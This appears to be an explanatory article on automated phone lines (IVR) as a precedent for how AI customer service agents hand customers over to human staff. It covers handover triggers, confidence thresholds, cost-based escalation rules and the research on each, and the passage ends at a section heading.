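# Phone menus as a precedent for how AI customer service agents hand over to humans

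## How automated phone lines work and why they hand callers to people

Automated phone lines use interactive voice response (IVR), in which a computer answers the call, plays recorded or synthetic speech, takes the caller's key presses or spoken words as input, and then either handles the request or transfers the caller to a person. Banks, phone companies, retailers and public bodies have run such lines for decades. The US Postal Service's line took more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021). In the last few years, companies have begun to use AI agents in the same role, by phone and in chat. These are customer service systems built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). They converse freely and may act on a customer's account, for instance by issuing a refund.

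Both kinds of system need a rule for when to hand the customer over to a human representative. Call centres usually call these representatives "agents", which has become confusing now that the machines are often called agents too.

### One call, from greeting to queue

Suppose a customer calls her phone company to disconnect a line she can no longer afford. Bernhard Suhm, a speech scientist at the research company BBN Technologies, used this example in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, a 2004 article in the trade magazine *Speech Technology*. She hears a greeting and then a menu in which no option quite fits. Some callers in her position choose "moving" and others "other", and the choice determines where the call goes next.

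Menus cause this trouble because they begin partway through the conversation. In *Building an Automatic Receptionist*, a 1998 paper from BT's laboratories in Britain, Edgington and Attwater split a service call into four phases. The customer describes the problem, the two sides work out which service fits it, the customer supplies the details that service needs, and the company delivers it. A human operator combines these phases and returns to them when something is unclear. A touch-tone menu starts at the second phase, leaving callers to define the problem in their heads. BT's own "150" line for residential customers worked this way, and people handled everything after the menu choice.

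Say she presses "other" and keys in her account number. The computer looks up the account and reads out her balance and the date of the next payment. Many callers want only that, and they hang up satisfied. The operator (the company or public body that runs the line) can count such a call towards its resolution rate, the share of contacts that solved the customer's problem by the operator's own test.

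A customer trying to cancel a line may leave the automated system before getting what she called for, which is known as in-system abandonment. She may instead press 0 or say "operator", which is known as zeroing out. Pressing 0 is one kind of trigger, an observable event that starts a handover. Repeated errors and listed topics, which might well include disconnection, can also be triggers. The escalation threshold is the level at which the handover happens. For example, a system might replay the menu after one unintelligible answer and transfer the call after the third, or it might transfer the call as soon as the predicted chance of failure passes a set figure.

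The handover puts her in a queue, and if she hangs up there, that is queue abandonment. If she holds on, a representative picks up, in better systems with her details already on the screen. *Speech Comes to the Call Center*, an article in Speech Technology by a manager at Unisys, which sold the software, shows the intended effect with a sample call. The caller uses the automated system to get a mortgage quotation, settles on a 30-year fixed-rate loan of $200,000, and asks for a loan officer, who greets him by name and repeats the terms back to him. If the menu has sent the customer to the wrong team, the first representative has to notice the mistake, and she has to wait and explain her problem again. Suhm, in Speech Technology, put the wasted time at one to three minutes per misrouted call. If she calls back two days later because the line is still live, the operator has a repeat contact,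 which is another contact from the same customer about the same problem within a set period.

The containment rate is the share of contacts that do not go on to a representative. A caller who hears her balance and is satisfied counts as contained, and so does a caller who gives up at the menu. Deflection means turning a contact away from representatives, either by redirecting it (to a website, for example) or by ending it.

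### From touch-tone to conversation

In January 1964, IBM announced an early ancestor of these systems, the 7770 Audio Response Unit. Callers could use it to query a mainframe computer by telephone, and it answered with words recorded on a magnetic drum, which held at most 128 words of half a second each. Manufacturers Bank of Detroit was installing one in 1965 so that tellers in its 64 branches could look up accounts. In 1973, the retailer Simpson-Sears let 2,000 selected customers in Toronto order from its catalogue on touch-tone phones, which send a different tone for each key. The customer service lines people now recognise appeared in the early 1980s, according to *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs* (Fluss, 2017).

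Speech input arrived almost as early as menus, at least in Japan, where more than 80% of telephones in 1981 still had rotary dials and could not send tones. That year NTT, the national phone company, opened a bank-balance service called Anser, which recognised sixteen words: the ten digits and six commands. By the early 1990s, Anser served over 600 banks and processed 360 million calls a year, according to *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994), a survey of the field by an AT&T researcher.

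AT&T set out to automate the work of the operators who set up collect and calling-card calls. Its researchers began in 1985 with a vocabulary of five words, four for the types of call and one for "operator", so the design let callers ask for a human from the start. In trials, about a fifth of what callers said contained something besides the command word, such as background noise or a polite sentence around "collect", but recognisers of the time assumed isolated words. In 1990 AT&T developed wordspotting, which picks the key word out of whatever surrounds it. The company ran field trials in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville in 1991 and 1992, then rolled the system out generally. Wilpon reports that wordspotting completed about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation, a figure that leaves out every call the designers had already judged unsuitable.

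Wordspotting works when callers know the name of what they want. Edgington and Attwater studied 752 calls to BT's general operator line and found that many callers do not. The median caller opened with 13 words, and the longest opening ran to 163. The callers used 1,228 different words, and by the end of the sample most calls still contained a new one. When Edgington and Attwater tried wordspotting on the transcripts, the error rate was about 2% on reverse-charge requests, where most callers named the service, and about 25% on calls that ended in a line test, where callers mostly described a fault. Spoken menus had the same weakness in a BT trial. Callers who wanted a reverse-charge call usually replied with the menu term, while those with a possible fault replied far less often.

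Those results supported using the open question that many lines now ask, "tell me in a few words why you are calling". AT&T's version, "How May I Help You", began customer trials in December 2000 (Joyce, 2002, *AT&T to Pay Accenture $2.6B for CRM*). The caller describes the problem, and a statistical classifier picks the most likely reason from a list. On live calls, according to Suhm's Speech Technology article, a system with more than 40 possible reasons classified each of the ten most common correctly at least half the time, but could do very badly on the rare ones. Many callers also said something too general to act on ("I have a question about my bill"), so designers had to add follow-up questions, which made the system a little more like a menu again.

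AI agents are the latest step. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, the Postal Service was already piloting what it called virtual agent technology for passport questions. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models was handling its customer chats. Such a system can deal with the part of a conversation where the customer explains a muddled problem and someone helps to sort it out, which Edgington and Attwater knew of no existing way to automate. A menu or a classifier can only choose from a list, so callers tend to notice when it finds no match, repeats a question or sends them to an absurd destination. But an AI agent can produce a plausible answer to almost anything, and the customer may have no way of knowing that the answer is wrong.

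### Who gains from automation

Rabiner's 1997 AT&T Labs paper, *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, said that phone companies brought speech recognition into their networks to cut the cost of human attendants and to sell services that attendants had made too expensive to offer. For customer service lines, cutting costs is the main reason. The AT&T contract that Joyce described, worth $2.6 billion over five years, was meant to halve the cost of customer care for long-distance callers, partly through voice recognition.

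The most direct cost comparison is between automated and staffed phone calls. ContactBabel, a British research firm, put an IVR session at 65p and a call with a representative at £3.87, about six times as much, in figures published by the trade website Call Centre Helper. Gartner, an American research firm, found a similar ratio across all channels. Its *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median of $1.84 for a self-service contact, including those through websites and apps, and $13.50 for one with a person. Gartner's 2019 figures of $0.10 and $8.01 imply an eighty-fold gap but are best treated as outdated.

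These are costs per contact, though, and a customer whose problem the machine doesn't solve may also need to contact a representative. If self-service costs *s*, a representative costs *h*, and the machine solves a share *r* of problems, then the average problem costs *s* + (1 − *r*) × *h*, provided every unsolved problem goes to a representative. With Gartner's medians, automation saves money once it solves more than about 14% of problems. At 41%, the average resolution rate that service managers report in Gartner's *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (2024), a problem costs about $9.80, compared with $13.50 if it goes straight to a representative.

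Customers report a much lower rate. Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers and found that self-service fully resolved only 14% of issues, and only 36% of those that customers called very simple. Some of the gap between 14% and 41% probably comes from how issues are counted. About a quarter of the customers never used self-service, and customers may not think of a quick balance check as an "issue". But leaving out the customers who never tried self-service raises 14% only to about 19%, and at that rate the average problem costs around $12.80, which is hardly a saving.

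The formula also assumes that the customer persists. If she gives up after the automated contact, the operator has spent $1.84 and avoided spending $13.50, just as if the machine had solved her problem, but she still has a phone line she cannot afford. This is the main reason operators and callers can want different things from the same system, and the people who built the early systems knew it. Wilpon wrote that when a machine replaces a human attendant, the benefit generally goes to the company, so callers may have little patience with the machine's errors.

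Callers do not always want to speak to a person. Anser gave Japanese bank customers their balances for about the price of a local call, and an automated line has no queue. Fluss, a consultant who advises companies on these systems, says many callers prefer a machine for simple business, provided it is well designed and lets them transfer when they need to. Suhm proposed crediting the automated system with the average seconds of representatives' time it saves per call, instead of the number of calls it keeps away from them. A line that collects the account number and sends the caller to the right team would then get credit for a good handover, which counts as a failure under a containment rate.

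### Staged handover and phased introduction

Automation can be gradual in two ways. In a staged handover, the system moves the customer to a human in steps within one conversation. It repeats the question, asks a simpler one, perhaps gets help from a representative in the background, and finally transfers the call. In a phased introduction, the operator expands what the machine handles and reduces human checking over weeks or months.

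Wilpon describes a plan by Northern Telecom, an equipment maker, for directory enquiries in Canada. A caller would choose English or French and say the name of a city. The system would recognise the city and transfer the call to an operator, who would see the information on a screen. The handover would come at a fixed point in each call. In later phases of the trial, the machine would handle more of the call, starting with the names of major businesses.

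Introducing automation in phases and handing callers to staff are separate practices, so evidence that one works is not evidence for the other. A company might give an AI agent to all its customers on one day, with a careful set of steps for passing them to staff, or widen a system's duties cautiously over a year while giving callers no way to reach a person. Phased introduction also requires a sound choice of what to automate next. In 2001 a phone company that BBN advised built a speech application for ordering telephone directories, but fewer than 1% of its calls were about directories, and about 0.1% of calls reached the application.

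Automated phone lines leave two questions open for designers of AI agents. The first is which handover designs anyone has tested on callers rather than just repeated as good practice, and whether the results hold for a machine that can sound fluent even when it is wrong. The second is which of the operators' measures of success, above all the containment rate, can improve while customers are worse off.

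## The signals that send a caller from the machine to a person

Phone systems mostly use four triggers to transfer a caller to a person: the caller asks for one, several answers in a row fail, the speech recogniser's confidence in its result is low, or the call concerns a topic that the operator always gives to staff. A single line can use all four. Researchers have tried some of these rules on real callers, while others follow custom.

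### The caller asks for a person

Zeroing out, or pressing 0 to reach a person, doesn't require the system to detect its own failures, because the caller usually knows whether she is making progress. But pressing 0 doesn't indicate what she wants. If she does it at the first menu, she enters a general queue, and the representative may have to transfer her again.

The best measurement of how often this happens comes from *A comparative study of speech in the call center* (Suhm, Bers and colleagues, 2002), a field study that compared a touch-tone menu with an open question. According to a summary by Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, 95,904 callers got the ordinary menu. A random subset of 3,759 went instead to a speech system that asked them to say briefly why they were calling, classified the answer and routed the call. On the touch-tone line, 24.9% of callers immediately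 pressed 0 and left the menu. With the open question, 88.5% described their reason, so at most 11.5% declined to, and some of those probably just stayed silent.

Callers also reached a destination faster with the open question, in an average of 16.5 seconds compared with 35.9, even though the speech system had to repeat its question more often. Much of the time was presumably saved because the system didn't read out a list.

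The evidence on misrouting is weaker. The speech system identified the right topic 78% of the time, but the comparison figure of 70–75% is Human Factors International's typical rate for a well-designed touch-tone line. On those figures, 22 calls in 100 go wrong instead of 25 to 30, and each one loses about 164 seconds. *Speech-enabled natural language call routing* (Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues, 2002) reported a similar gain on real traffic, with 28% fewer misrouted calls. Both teams included Suhm and other staff of BBN, which sold the router. I would still trust the times and the rate of zeroing out, because the study was large and assigned callers to the two systems at random.

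Open questions do not suit every phone line, though. Witt and Williams (2003), in *Two Studies of Open vs. Directed Dialog Strategies in Spoken Dialog Systems*, tested prompts on live calls to a consumer electronics company's support hotline. A prompt that listed the choices got a usable first answer from 47–67% of callers, depending on the greeting. An open question, followed by the choices after a pause, got one from 31–46%, although only 44 to 60 callers heard each open version. On a telecoms company's personnel line for employees, the two styles did about equally well. Witt and Williams attributed the difference to familiarity, since employees knew what the line was for and the hotline's callers often did not.

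### Silence and unrecognised answers

On the hotline, between 14% and 45% of callers said nothing after the first prompt. A phone system needs a rule for this, and the standard form comes from VoiceXML, a markup language for phone dialogues published by the web standards body W3C. VoiceXML defines a no-input event, for when the caller does not respond within a time limit, and a no-match event, for when the caller's speech or key press fits none of the expected answers. The system counts each event separately at each question, and the designer writes a response for each count.

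Suppose a widow calls her late husband's phone company. The line below is modeled on the example in Microsoft's developer documentation page *nomatch element*, but it ends in a transfer.

| What the caller does | Event | No-match count | No-input count | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the opening question over traffic noise | No-match | 1 | 0 | Apologises and asks her to put it another way |
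| Says nothing | No-input | 1 | 1 | Says it heard nothing and repeats the question |
| "It's about my husband's phone" | No-match | 2 | 1 | Offers choices: "balance", "payment", "lost phone" or "cancel" |
| "He died last month" | No-match | 3 | 1 | Switches to keys: 1 for balance, 2 for payment, and so on |
| Presses 0 | No-match | 4 | 1 | Transfers her to a representative |

This is the usual sequence after errors, in which the system rephrases the question, offers choices, switches to key presses and then transfers the caller. But the caller has failed five times before the transfer, because silence and unrecognised speech are counted separately. The counters also reset when the caller leaves a form (a group of related questions) and re-enters it, so someone who keeps returning to the main menu could keep failing without ever being transferred. A designer can avoid both problems by keeping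 one count of failures for the whole call.

The VoiceXML standard transfers a caller to a person only if the designer writes the transfer in. By default, the system lets the caller try again after a no-match or a no-input. One W3C example refuses entry and ends the session after the third no-match. Microsoft's original example ends the call at the fourth no-match, and a companion example from Microsoft ends it at the third no-input. These are teaching samples, so they are weak evidence of how live phone lines work.

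Some of the steps have been through a proper test. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, had 46 people book meeting rooms by phone at Carnegie Mellon University. For half of them, the system chose at random among ten responses whenever it could not interpret an answer. The recovery rate is how often the caller's next turn was then understood correctly:

| Response to a failed turn | Recovery rate |
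|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Give full help, with sample answers | 58.5% |
| Give sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeat the original question | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three could be due to chance, but all three clearly beat asking the caller to repeat, which is a common first step. Asking for a repeat worked better when a person listening in chose when to do it. Witt and Williams found a compatible result on the personnel line, where following an open question with a list of choices raised the share of usable answers, but following one list with another lowered it. So there is decent evidence for changing the approach after a failure, but less for the exact order of the steps.

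Offering choices still leaves many callers stuck. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* describes a live trial in which 16% of callers failed at the open question and heard a second prompt with examples of what to say. Their answers shrank from 7.7 words to 2.9, which should have made them easier to recognise. But the system rejected 39% of them, compared with 14% at the first prompt, and only about 20% of the callers who heard the second prompt reached the right place through it. These callers were the hard cases, with background noise, strong accents or no wish to cooperate. After two attempts, about 13% of all callers still lacked a correct destination.

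There is also some evidence for switching to keys. Suhm puts the accuracy of digit entry at 80–90% by touch-tone and 60–75% by speech. Lai and Lee (2002), in *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation*, found that their 16 participants picked up phone messages faster and more successfully with keys, although most preferred speaking.

The number of failures before a transfer, often three, is set by custom. Bohus and Rudnicky cite that rule as a simple heuristic, and none of the ten responses to failed turns they studied was a transfer. Their data do suggest that waiting is harmful. In their model, when the share of uninterpretable turns rose from 10% to 30%, the chance of completing the task fell from 90% to 52%. One error also made another more likely on the next turn. Non-native English speakers, 12 of the 46 participants, had about twice the rate of failed turns and completed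 44% of their tasks, against 85% for native speakers. A fixed count therefore puts the callers the recogniser understands least through the most failures.

### Low confidence

A recogniser also attaches a confidence score to its result, from 0 to 1. VoiceXML rejects any result below a threshold, 0.5 by default, and treats it as a no-match. Designers can add a higher threshold, below which the system checks the answer with the caller, and one W3C example sets it at 0.7. Together these give a three-way rule:

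- **Accept** at 0.7 or above, and act on the answer.
- **Confirm** from 0.5 up to 0.7 ("You want to report a lost phone, is that right?").
- **Reject** below 0.5, ask again, and add one to the no-match count.

Under this rule, low confidence leads to a handover only indirectly, through the counter. One of the two numbers is a default and the other is an illustration, and an operator would have to work out its own from recorded calls.

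A system that relies on confidence scores can reject a correct interpretation or act on a wrong one. In the room-booking study, the system had correctly interpreted about 40% of the turns it rejected for low confidence. But acting on a wrong interpretation reduced the chance of success about twice as much as failing to interpret the answer at all, which is a reason to accept some needless rejections. Asking the caller to confirm adds a turn but avoids both errors if she answers clearly.

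A system can also use confidence to send a call straight to a person. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter, in *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing* (1999), built such a router at Bell Laboratories for a financial services call centre. From 3,753 transcribed calls that staff had sent to 23 departments, they built a profile of the words and phrases each department's callers used, with more weight on phrases that pointed to few departments. "Stop payment", which came up only in calls to deposit services, therefore counted for more than "check", which came up in calls to many departments.

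The router compares a new request with each department's profile and calculates a similarity score, *x*. The same score can mean different things for different departments, so the router converts it into a confidence value, 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)), with *a* and *b* fitted to that department's past calls. If exactly one department has a confidence value above 0.2, the call goes there. If none does, it goes to an operator. If several do, the router asks a question. For example, "Car loans please" fits two departments, one for new loans and one for existing ones. If the router cannot find a useful question, it sends the call to an operator.

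Chu-Carroll and Carpenter tested this first on exact transcripts and then on the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 23%:

| Share of all calls | Exact transcripts | Recognised speech |
|---|---|---|
| Routed correctly | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Routed wrongly | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Sent to an operator | 10.2% | 9.3% |

With exact transcripts, the router sent 10.2% of calls to an operator and routed 93.8% of the rest correctly. Recognition errors cut correct routing by about 4% (3.4 percentage points of all calls), which Chu-Carroll and Carpenter took as a sign of robustness. But wrong routings nearly doubled, and the share of calls going to an operator fell slightly. The recognition errors did not lower the router's confidence, so the trigger did not send more callers to an operator when they most needed one.

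This was an offline test on recorded calls, and Chu-Carroll and Carpenter combined routing results from 389 calls with results on follow-up questions from 157 others. The call centre's human operators misrouted perhaps 5–10% of calls or more, so the machine's error rate was within the human range.

The results involve a trade-off between coverage, the share of calls the machine keeps, and accuracy, the share of those it gets right. A higher threshold makes the machine give up its least certain calls, which lowers coverage and normally raises accuracy. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter quote figures for a rival AT&T router that show the price. Working from recognised speech, it got 78% right when it rejected 12% of calls and 83% right when it rejected 40%. If those accuracies apply to the calls it kept, then out of every 100 calls:

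- Rejecting 12 left about 69 right and 19 wrong.
- Rejecting 40 left about 50 right and 10 wrong.

The extra 28 rejections prevented about 9 misrouted calls but also turned away about 19 that the machine would have routed correctly. The tradeoff was much better with exact transcripts, where raising the rejection rate from 10% to 40% lifted accuracy from 84% to 94%. So the value of a stricter threshold depends heavily on how well the confidence score separates good results from bad ones. It also depends on how bad a misrouted call is compared with an unnecessary transfer. Later designers took this into account and tried to predict failures before they happened.

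### Topics that always go to a person

Many operators would not want a machine to handle an emergency, a fraud report or a bereavement even if it could. For these topics, a menu choice, a keyword or a classifier's label triggers an immediate transfer, even if nothing has gone wrong in the call.

The system has to recognise the topic, however, and the widow in the example never used a word on the list. Most callers don't name the department they need. In the 4,497 calls that Chu-Carroll and Carpenter analysed, 21% of callers named it, 73% described what they wanted to do, and 6% explained it in a roundabout way. A keyword list will miss many callers in the last two groups.

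The problem is worse for rare reasons for calling, which the classifier in Suhm's Speech Technology article could handle badly. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's call centre had nearly 100 departments, but their experiments covered only the 23 that had received more than ten calls in the sample. Credit card fraud was among them, but a small bereavement team could easily have been left out, and the router would then have had no way to send callers there.

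Operators can reduce the risk by naming the sensitive topics aloud, as in Suhm's trial, where the second prompt listed reporting a lost or stolen phone as a choice. They can also transfer callers on weaker evidence for these topics than for others, because a billing question sent to the fraud team wastes a few minutes, while a missed fraud report may cost the customer her savings.

None of these studies tested a list of topics as a safeguard, so the practice rests on custom. I think it is sensible, because choosing the topics is mainly a judgement about harm. But whether the system catches calls on those topics has to be tested, and a high average accuracy is almost no evidence that it does. A similar custom comes from Speech Technology's *It's All About the Caller*, which advises designers to make the system recognise swearing and send those callers to a representative.

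### Hidden and disabled exits

Whoever runs the menu can leave the exit to a person working but never mention it, or can switch it off. Switching it off takes no effort in VoiceXML, because a key that the menu does not list counts as a no-match. When the widow pressed 0, she got her transfer only because it was her fourth no-match. In Microsoft's example, pressing 0 brings up help, which repeats the choices. On the voice platform described in Nuance's *Information events*, the default response to "help" tells the caller that no operator is available and then repeats the question.

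The operator's case for doing this is partly cost. *Avoiding the Speech Rec. Wreck*, an article on the trade site destinationCRM, calls zero the key that contact centre managers dread. Operators can also argue that callers who go to an agent from the first menu lengthen the queue for those who really need one, and that many of them reach the wrong team.

There is some evidence that callers use a way out of the menu when they know about it. Witt and Williams cite a study of an automated banking service in which 69% of participants asked for help on their first turn when given one style of prompt. Asking for help is not the same as asking for a person, but an operator might reasonably expect many callers to use a prominent "press 0".

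Hiding the option to reach a person is a poor way to choose who gets through, though. Bohus and Rudnicky told participants beforehand that they could say "help" at any time, but people did so in only 7 of 226 sessions. If callers forget an option they have just been told about, few will discover one that nobody has mentioned, and those who do will tend to be people with practice at phone menus.

The callers who stay in the automated system may be those who cope with it worst. Human Factors International also summarises a 2002 study by Delude, in which 22 students and 22 older people each tried six automated phone systems. Of the students, 82% completed five or six of the tasks, compared with 32% of the older participants. Half of the older participants completed only one or two. Both groups ran into much the same difficulties, but the older participants usually could not recover from an error.

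There is less good data on what callers do when they cannot find an exit. The destinationCRM article says that long, confusing menus drive them to press zero. Others presumably hang up or choose any option that might lead to a person. *It's All About the Caller* recommends making the exit obvious, because callers who know they can leave may be more willing to carry on. This trade-press advice is plausible but poorly tested, as is the operators' fear of an obvious exit. Testing both would require a trial that announced the exit to some callers on a line and hid it from others.

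The field study by Suhm and colleagues suggests that making the first question easier to answer may also reduce zeroing out. A company worried about callers arriving with no stated reason could ask for one after they press 0, then transfer them whether or not they reply.

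## Setting the threshold from predicted failure and cost

Automated phone systems commonly transfer a call to a human after three failed answers or when a confidence score falls below 0.5. The system's operator can set a better threshold by estimating how likely the call is to fail and what each possible outcome would cost.

### The break-even rule

Take a caller partway through an automated call. Transferring her now costs *H*, the price of a staffed call. Keeping her costs *K*, the price of the remaining automated steps, whether or not they help her. If the machine then fails, which happens with probability *p*, the operator pays for the staffed call anyway and also bears *F*, the extra harm of the failure (a repeat contact, say, or a lost customer). Keeping her therefore costs *K* + *p*(*H* + *F*) on average, and transferring is cheaper when

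*p* > (*H* − *K*) / (*H* + *F*)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. The example below sets *H* to $5.91, the cost the USPS Office of Inspector General calculated for a staffed package-tracking call, and *K* to $0.30. The value of *K* is invented because the same office put the extra cost of a contained call at zero. The values of *F* are also invented.

| Extra harm of a failure (*F*) | Transfer when the chance of failure exceeds |
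|---|---|
| $0 | 0.95 |
| $2 | 0.71 |
| $10 | 0.35 |
| $50 | 0.10 |
| $500 | 0.01 |

A single threshold for all topics is wrong for at least some of them, because failures differ in cost. A failed balance enquiry might cost $2 and a failed report of a stolen card $50 or much more. If a phone line used a threshold of 0.71 for both, it would keep fraud callers with the machine even when the machine was more likely than not to fail them. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 for both would send staff a large share of the balance enquiries. The advice to transfer fraud calls on weaker evidence follows from the same rule, because *F* is larger for those calls.

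If the system does not know the topic yet, it can use the average harm, weighted by how likely each topic is. If there is a 5% chance that the call is about fraud and a 95% chance that it is about a balance, the expected harm is $4.40 and the threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.54, assuming the machine is equally likely to fail at either. Even a small chance of a serious topic should make the system noticeably quicker to hand over.

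The rule also assumes that the representative always gets it right, but human operators misroute calls too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one, and includes the senior's chance of success. If a representative's mistake costs as much as the machine's, the representative's error rate is added to the threshold. With a 10% error rate, the threshold for a $50 harm rises from 0.10 to 0.20. A transfer to a badly trained or wrongly chosen team is worth less, so the machine should keep trying a little longer before making one.

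### Predicting failure from the first two exchanges

*p* is the harder quantity to get. The best-documented early attempt to predict it used AT&T's "How May I Help You" system in experimental trials on live calls at a customer care centre. *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde et al., 2000) reported a first version, and *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary et al., 2002) reported a fuller one based on 4,692 dialogues.

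The system sorted requests into 14 tasks, such as giving credit for a misdialled number, plus an "other" category for requests it had to pass to an operator. A representative listened to every call and was told to take over if she saw problems. Each call ended in one of four ways: the machine did the task, the machine did the wrong task, the representative took over, or the caller hung up. Walker and colleagues classed the last three as "problematic", and these made up about a third of the calls. They acknowledged that the labels were noisy, since a caller may hang up because her child has started crying, and some representatives step in sooner than others.

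They then trained a program called RIPPER, which learns a list of if-then rules from examples, on 3,825 of the dialogues and tested it on the other 867. Its inputs came from three parts of the system:

- From the speech recogniser, the words it heard, how many there were, how long the caller spoke and whether she used the keypad.
- From the language-understanding component, its confidence in each of the 15 categories, the gap between the top two, and whether the caller seemed to have changed her request.
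- From the component that ran the conversation, the number of repeated questions and confirmations so far.

A separate classifier added a prediction of whether the system had understood each answer. One learned rule flagged a call when the second answer seemed to have been misunderstood, the system had labelled the caller's request as dialling a number, and the caller had spoken for more than about three seconds. In other words, the system tended to mistake long answers for dialling requests.

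| What the predictor had seen | Best accuracy with automatic inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts success) | 67.1% |
| First exchange | 70.1% |
| First two exchanges | 80.3% |
| Whole call | 87.0% |

After two exchanges, the predictor was 13.2 percentage points more accurate than the baseline. The 2000 version gained 7 points after one exchange and 14 after two, so the second exchange held its value better than the first. The 80.3% accuracy came from inputs that were not specific to AT&T's tasks, which suggests that other phone lines could use the same approach. The predictor also added little cost, since the system already logged all its inputs.

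When the predictor flagged a call after one exchange, the call turned out to be problematic 56.6% of the time. After two exchanges, that rose to 79.7%. If a failure does $2 of harm, the break-even threshold is 0.71, which only the second figure exceeds, so the system should hear one more answer before transferring the flagged callers. The break-even formula leaves out the option of asking one more question and then deciding, because it only compares transferring now with staying to the end.

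The usefulness of a yes-or-no prediction also depends on how much harm a failure does. After two exchanges, about 81% of the flagged calls in one breakdown of the test set were problematic, as were about 21% of the others. With the costs used above, acting on the flag only makes sense if a failure does between about $1 and $21 of harm. Below that range, it is cheaper to keep everyone in the automated system. Above it, even an unflagged call is too risky, and the operator should send everyone to a person. At $50 a failure, this predictor would be no help, despite being right about 80% of the time. A system for high-stakes calls needs a predictor that can identify calls with almost no risk, which is much harder.

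The same breakdown shows which failures the predictor noticed:

| What actually happened | Test calls | Share the predictor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine did the task | 582 | 5.9% |
| Machine did the wrong task | 108 | 31.5% |
| Representative took over | 104 | 58.7% |
| Caller hung up | 73 | 64.4% |

The predictor missed 68.5% of the calls in which the machine did the wrong task. In one of these, a caller wanted to know how much was owed on a bill. The system treated this as a request to bill a call to another number, collected the numbers it needed, put the call through and thanked the caller. The exchange gave the system no sign of a breakdown. The predictor caught this type of failure least often, and it is the type most like an AI agent giving a fluent but wrong answer.

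Walker and colleagues tested whether such calls can be predicted at all by retraining the program on equal numbers of successes and wrong-task calls. It then caught 78.6% of the wrong-task calls but also flagged 38.9% of the successes. At the real proportions in the test set, that would mean about 226 needless transfers to catch 85 wrong-task calls. This is better than transferring nobody if each wrong-task call does more than about $14.60 of harm. The program could therefore predict wrong-task calls, but only weakly, and whether to use its predictions depends on *F*.

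That also shows why accuracy is a poor target for a transfer rule. Accuracy treats a needless transfer and a missed failure as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With the costs above, that threshold is right only when *F* is about $5.31. Walker and colleagues named the two costs "lost automation cost" and "system failure cost", noted that the balance between them would differ between installations, and left the weighting to later work.

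### Microsoft's directory calls

*Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004), a study at Microsoft, did include costs. It used logs of nearly 60,000 calls to VoiceDialer, a speech system that handled the company's internal directory calls for several years. VoiceDialer tried to match what the caller said to one of more than 20,000 names. It allowed at most four recognitions per call, or fewer if it reached an error limit. The system connected 45% of callers to the person they wanted. Another 23% asked for an operator, 13% hung up, and 12% reached the error limit. Most of the rest asked for someone the system decided was not in the directory.

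Their method had three parts:

1. **A failure model.** For each recognition, they trained a model on the logs to predict how the call would end. By the fourth recognition it was right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the commonest outcome.
2. **A queue term.** A transferred caller has to wait, and some callers give up while waiting. A queueing model estimated the wait, so the cost of a transfer rose when the operators were busy.
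3. **A decision rule.** After each recognition, the system would compare the expected cost of continuing with the expected cost of transferring at once, and would transfer the caller if that was cheaper.

This is the break-even rule with an *H* that changes with the queue. The system can hand over a caller who is only slightly likely to fail when it is quiet, but should keep serving the same caller when it is busy. A fixed limit of three or four errors cannot adjust to the queue.

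Paek and Horvitz compared their rule with a simpler transfer rule at the fourth recognition:

| | Share transferred of calls that would have failed | Share transferred of calls that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Paek and Horvitz's rule | 52.6% | 4.7% |
| Simpler rule | 88.9% | 28.4% |

Their rule looks far more precise, and it saved the company operators' time, but it left nearly half of the failing callers with the machine after four attempts. Which rule is better again depends on *F*. For every 100 failing and 100 succeeding calls, the simpler rule transfers about 36 more failing callers and about 24 more callers who did not need a transfer. If half the calls at that point are going to fail, then with the Postal Service's *H* and the invented *K*, the extra transfers are worth it when a failure does more than about $3.40 of harm. A failure may well do less harm than that to someone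 trying to reach a colleague, but the simpler rule would be much better for a customer reporting a stolen card.

At the first recognition, Paek and Horvitz's rule transferred only 1.5% of the calls that would have failed. This is probably mainly because the rule counts the saving from automation as a benefit. All of that saving is still available at the start of the call, so a modest chance of success is enough to justify another try. A poor failure model is probably not the main reason, because a later model built on the same system's logs predicted outcomes well at that point. Trying again is correct on the company's accounts, but a caller with little chance of success may have to go through three more rounds before the rule transfers her.

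These results have three limits. First, the rule ran on logs of past calls. The logs are quite good evidence of what happens to callers who stay with the automated system, because the old system kept nearly everyone until it failed or they left. But they give no evidence of how callers behave after an early transfer. Some might hang up in the queue, and regular callers might learn that mumbling gets them to a person quickly.

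The second is that the calculation ignored the load its own transfers would create. Transferring a call that would have ended with an operator anyway mostly brings the work forward, but transferring one that would have succeeded, or whose caller would have hung up, adds work. The extra work lengthens waits, and longer waits should lead the rule to transfer fewer calls. A company would have to find the point where these two effects balance before relying on the threshold, using queueing theory to work out how fast waits grow.

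The third, and probably the most important for customers, is that the rule minimised the company's costs.

### Whose costs the rule counts

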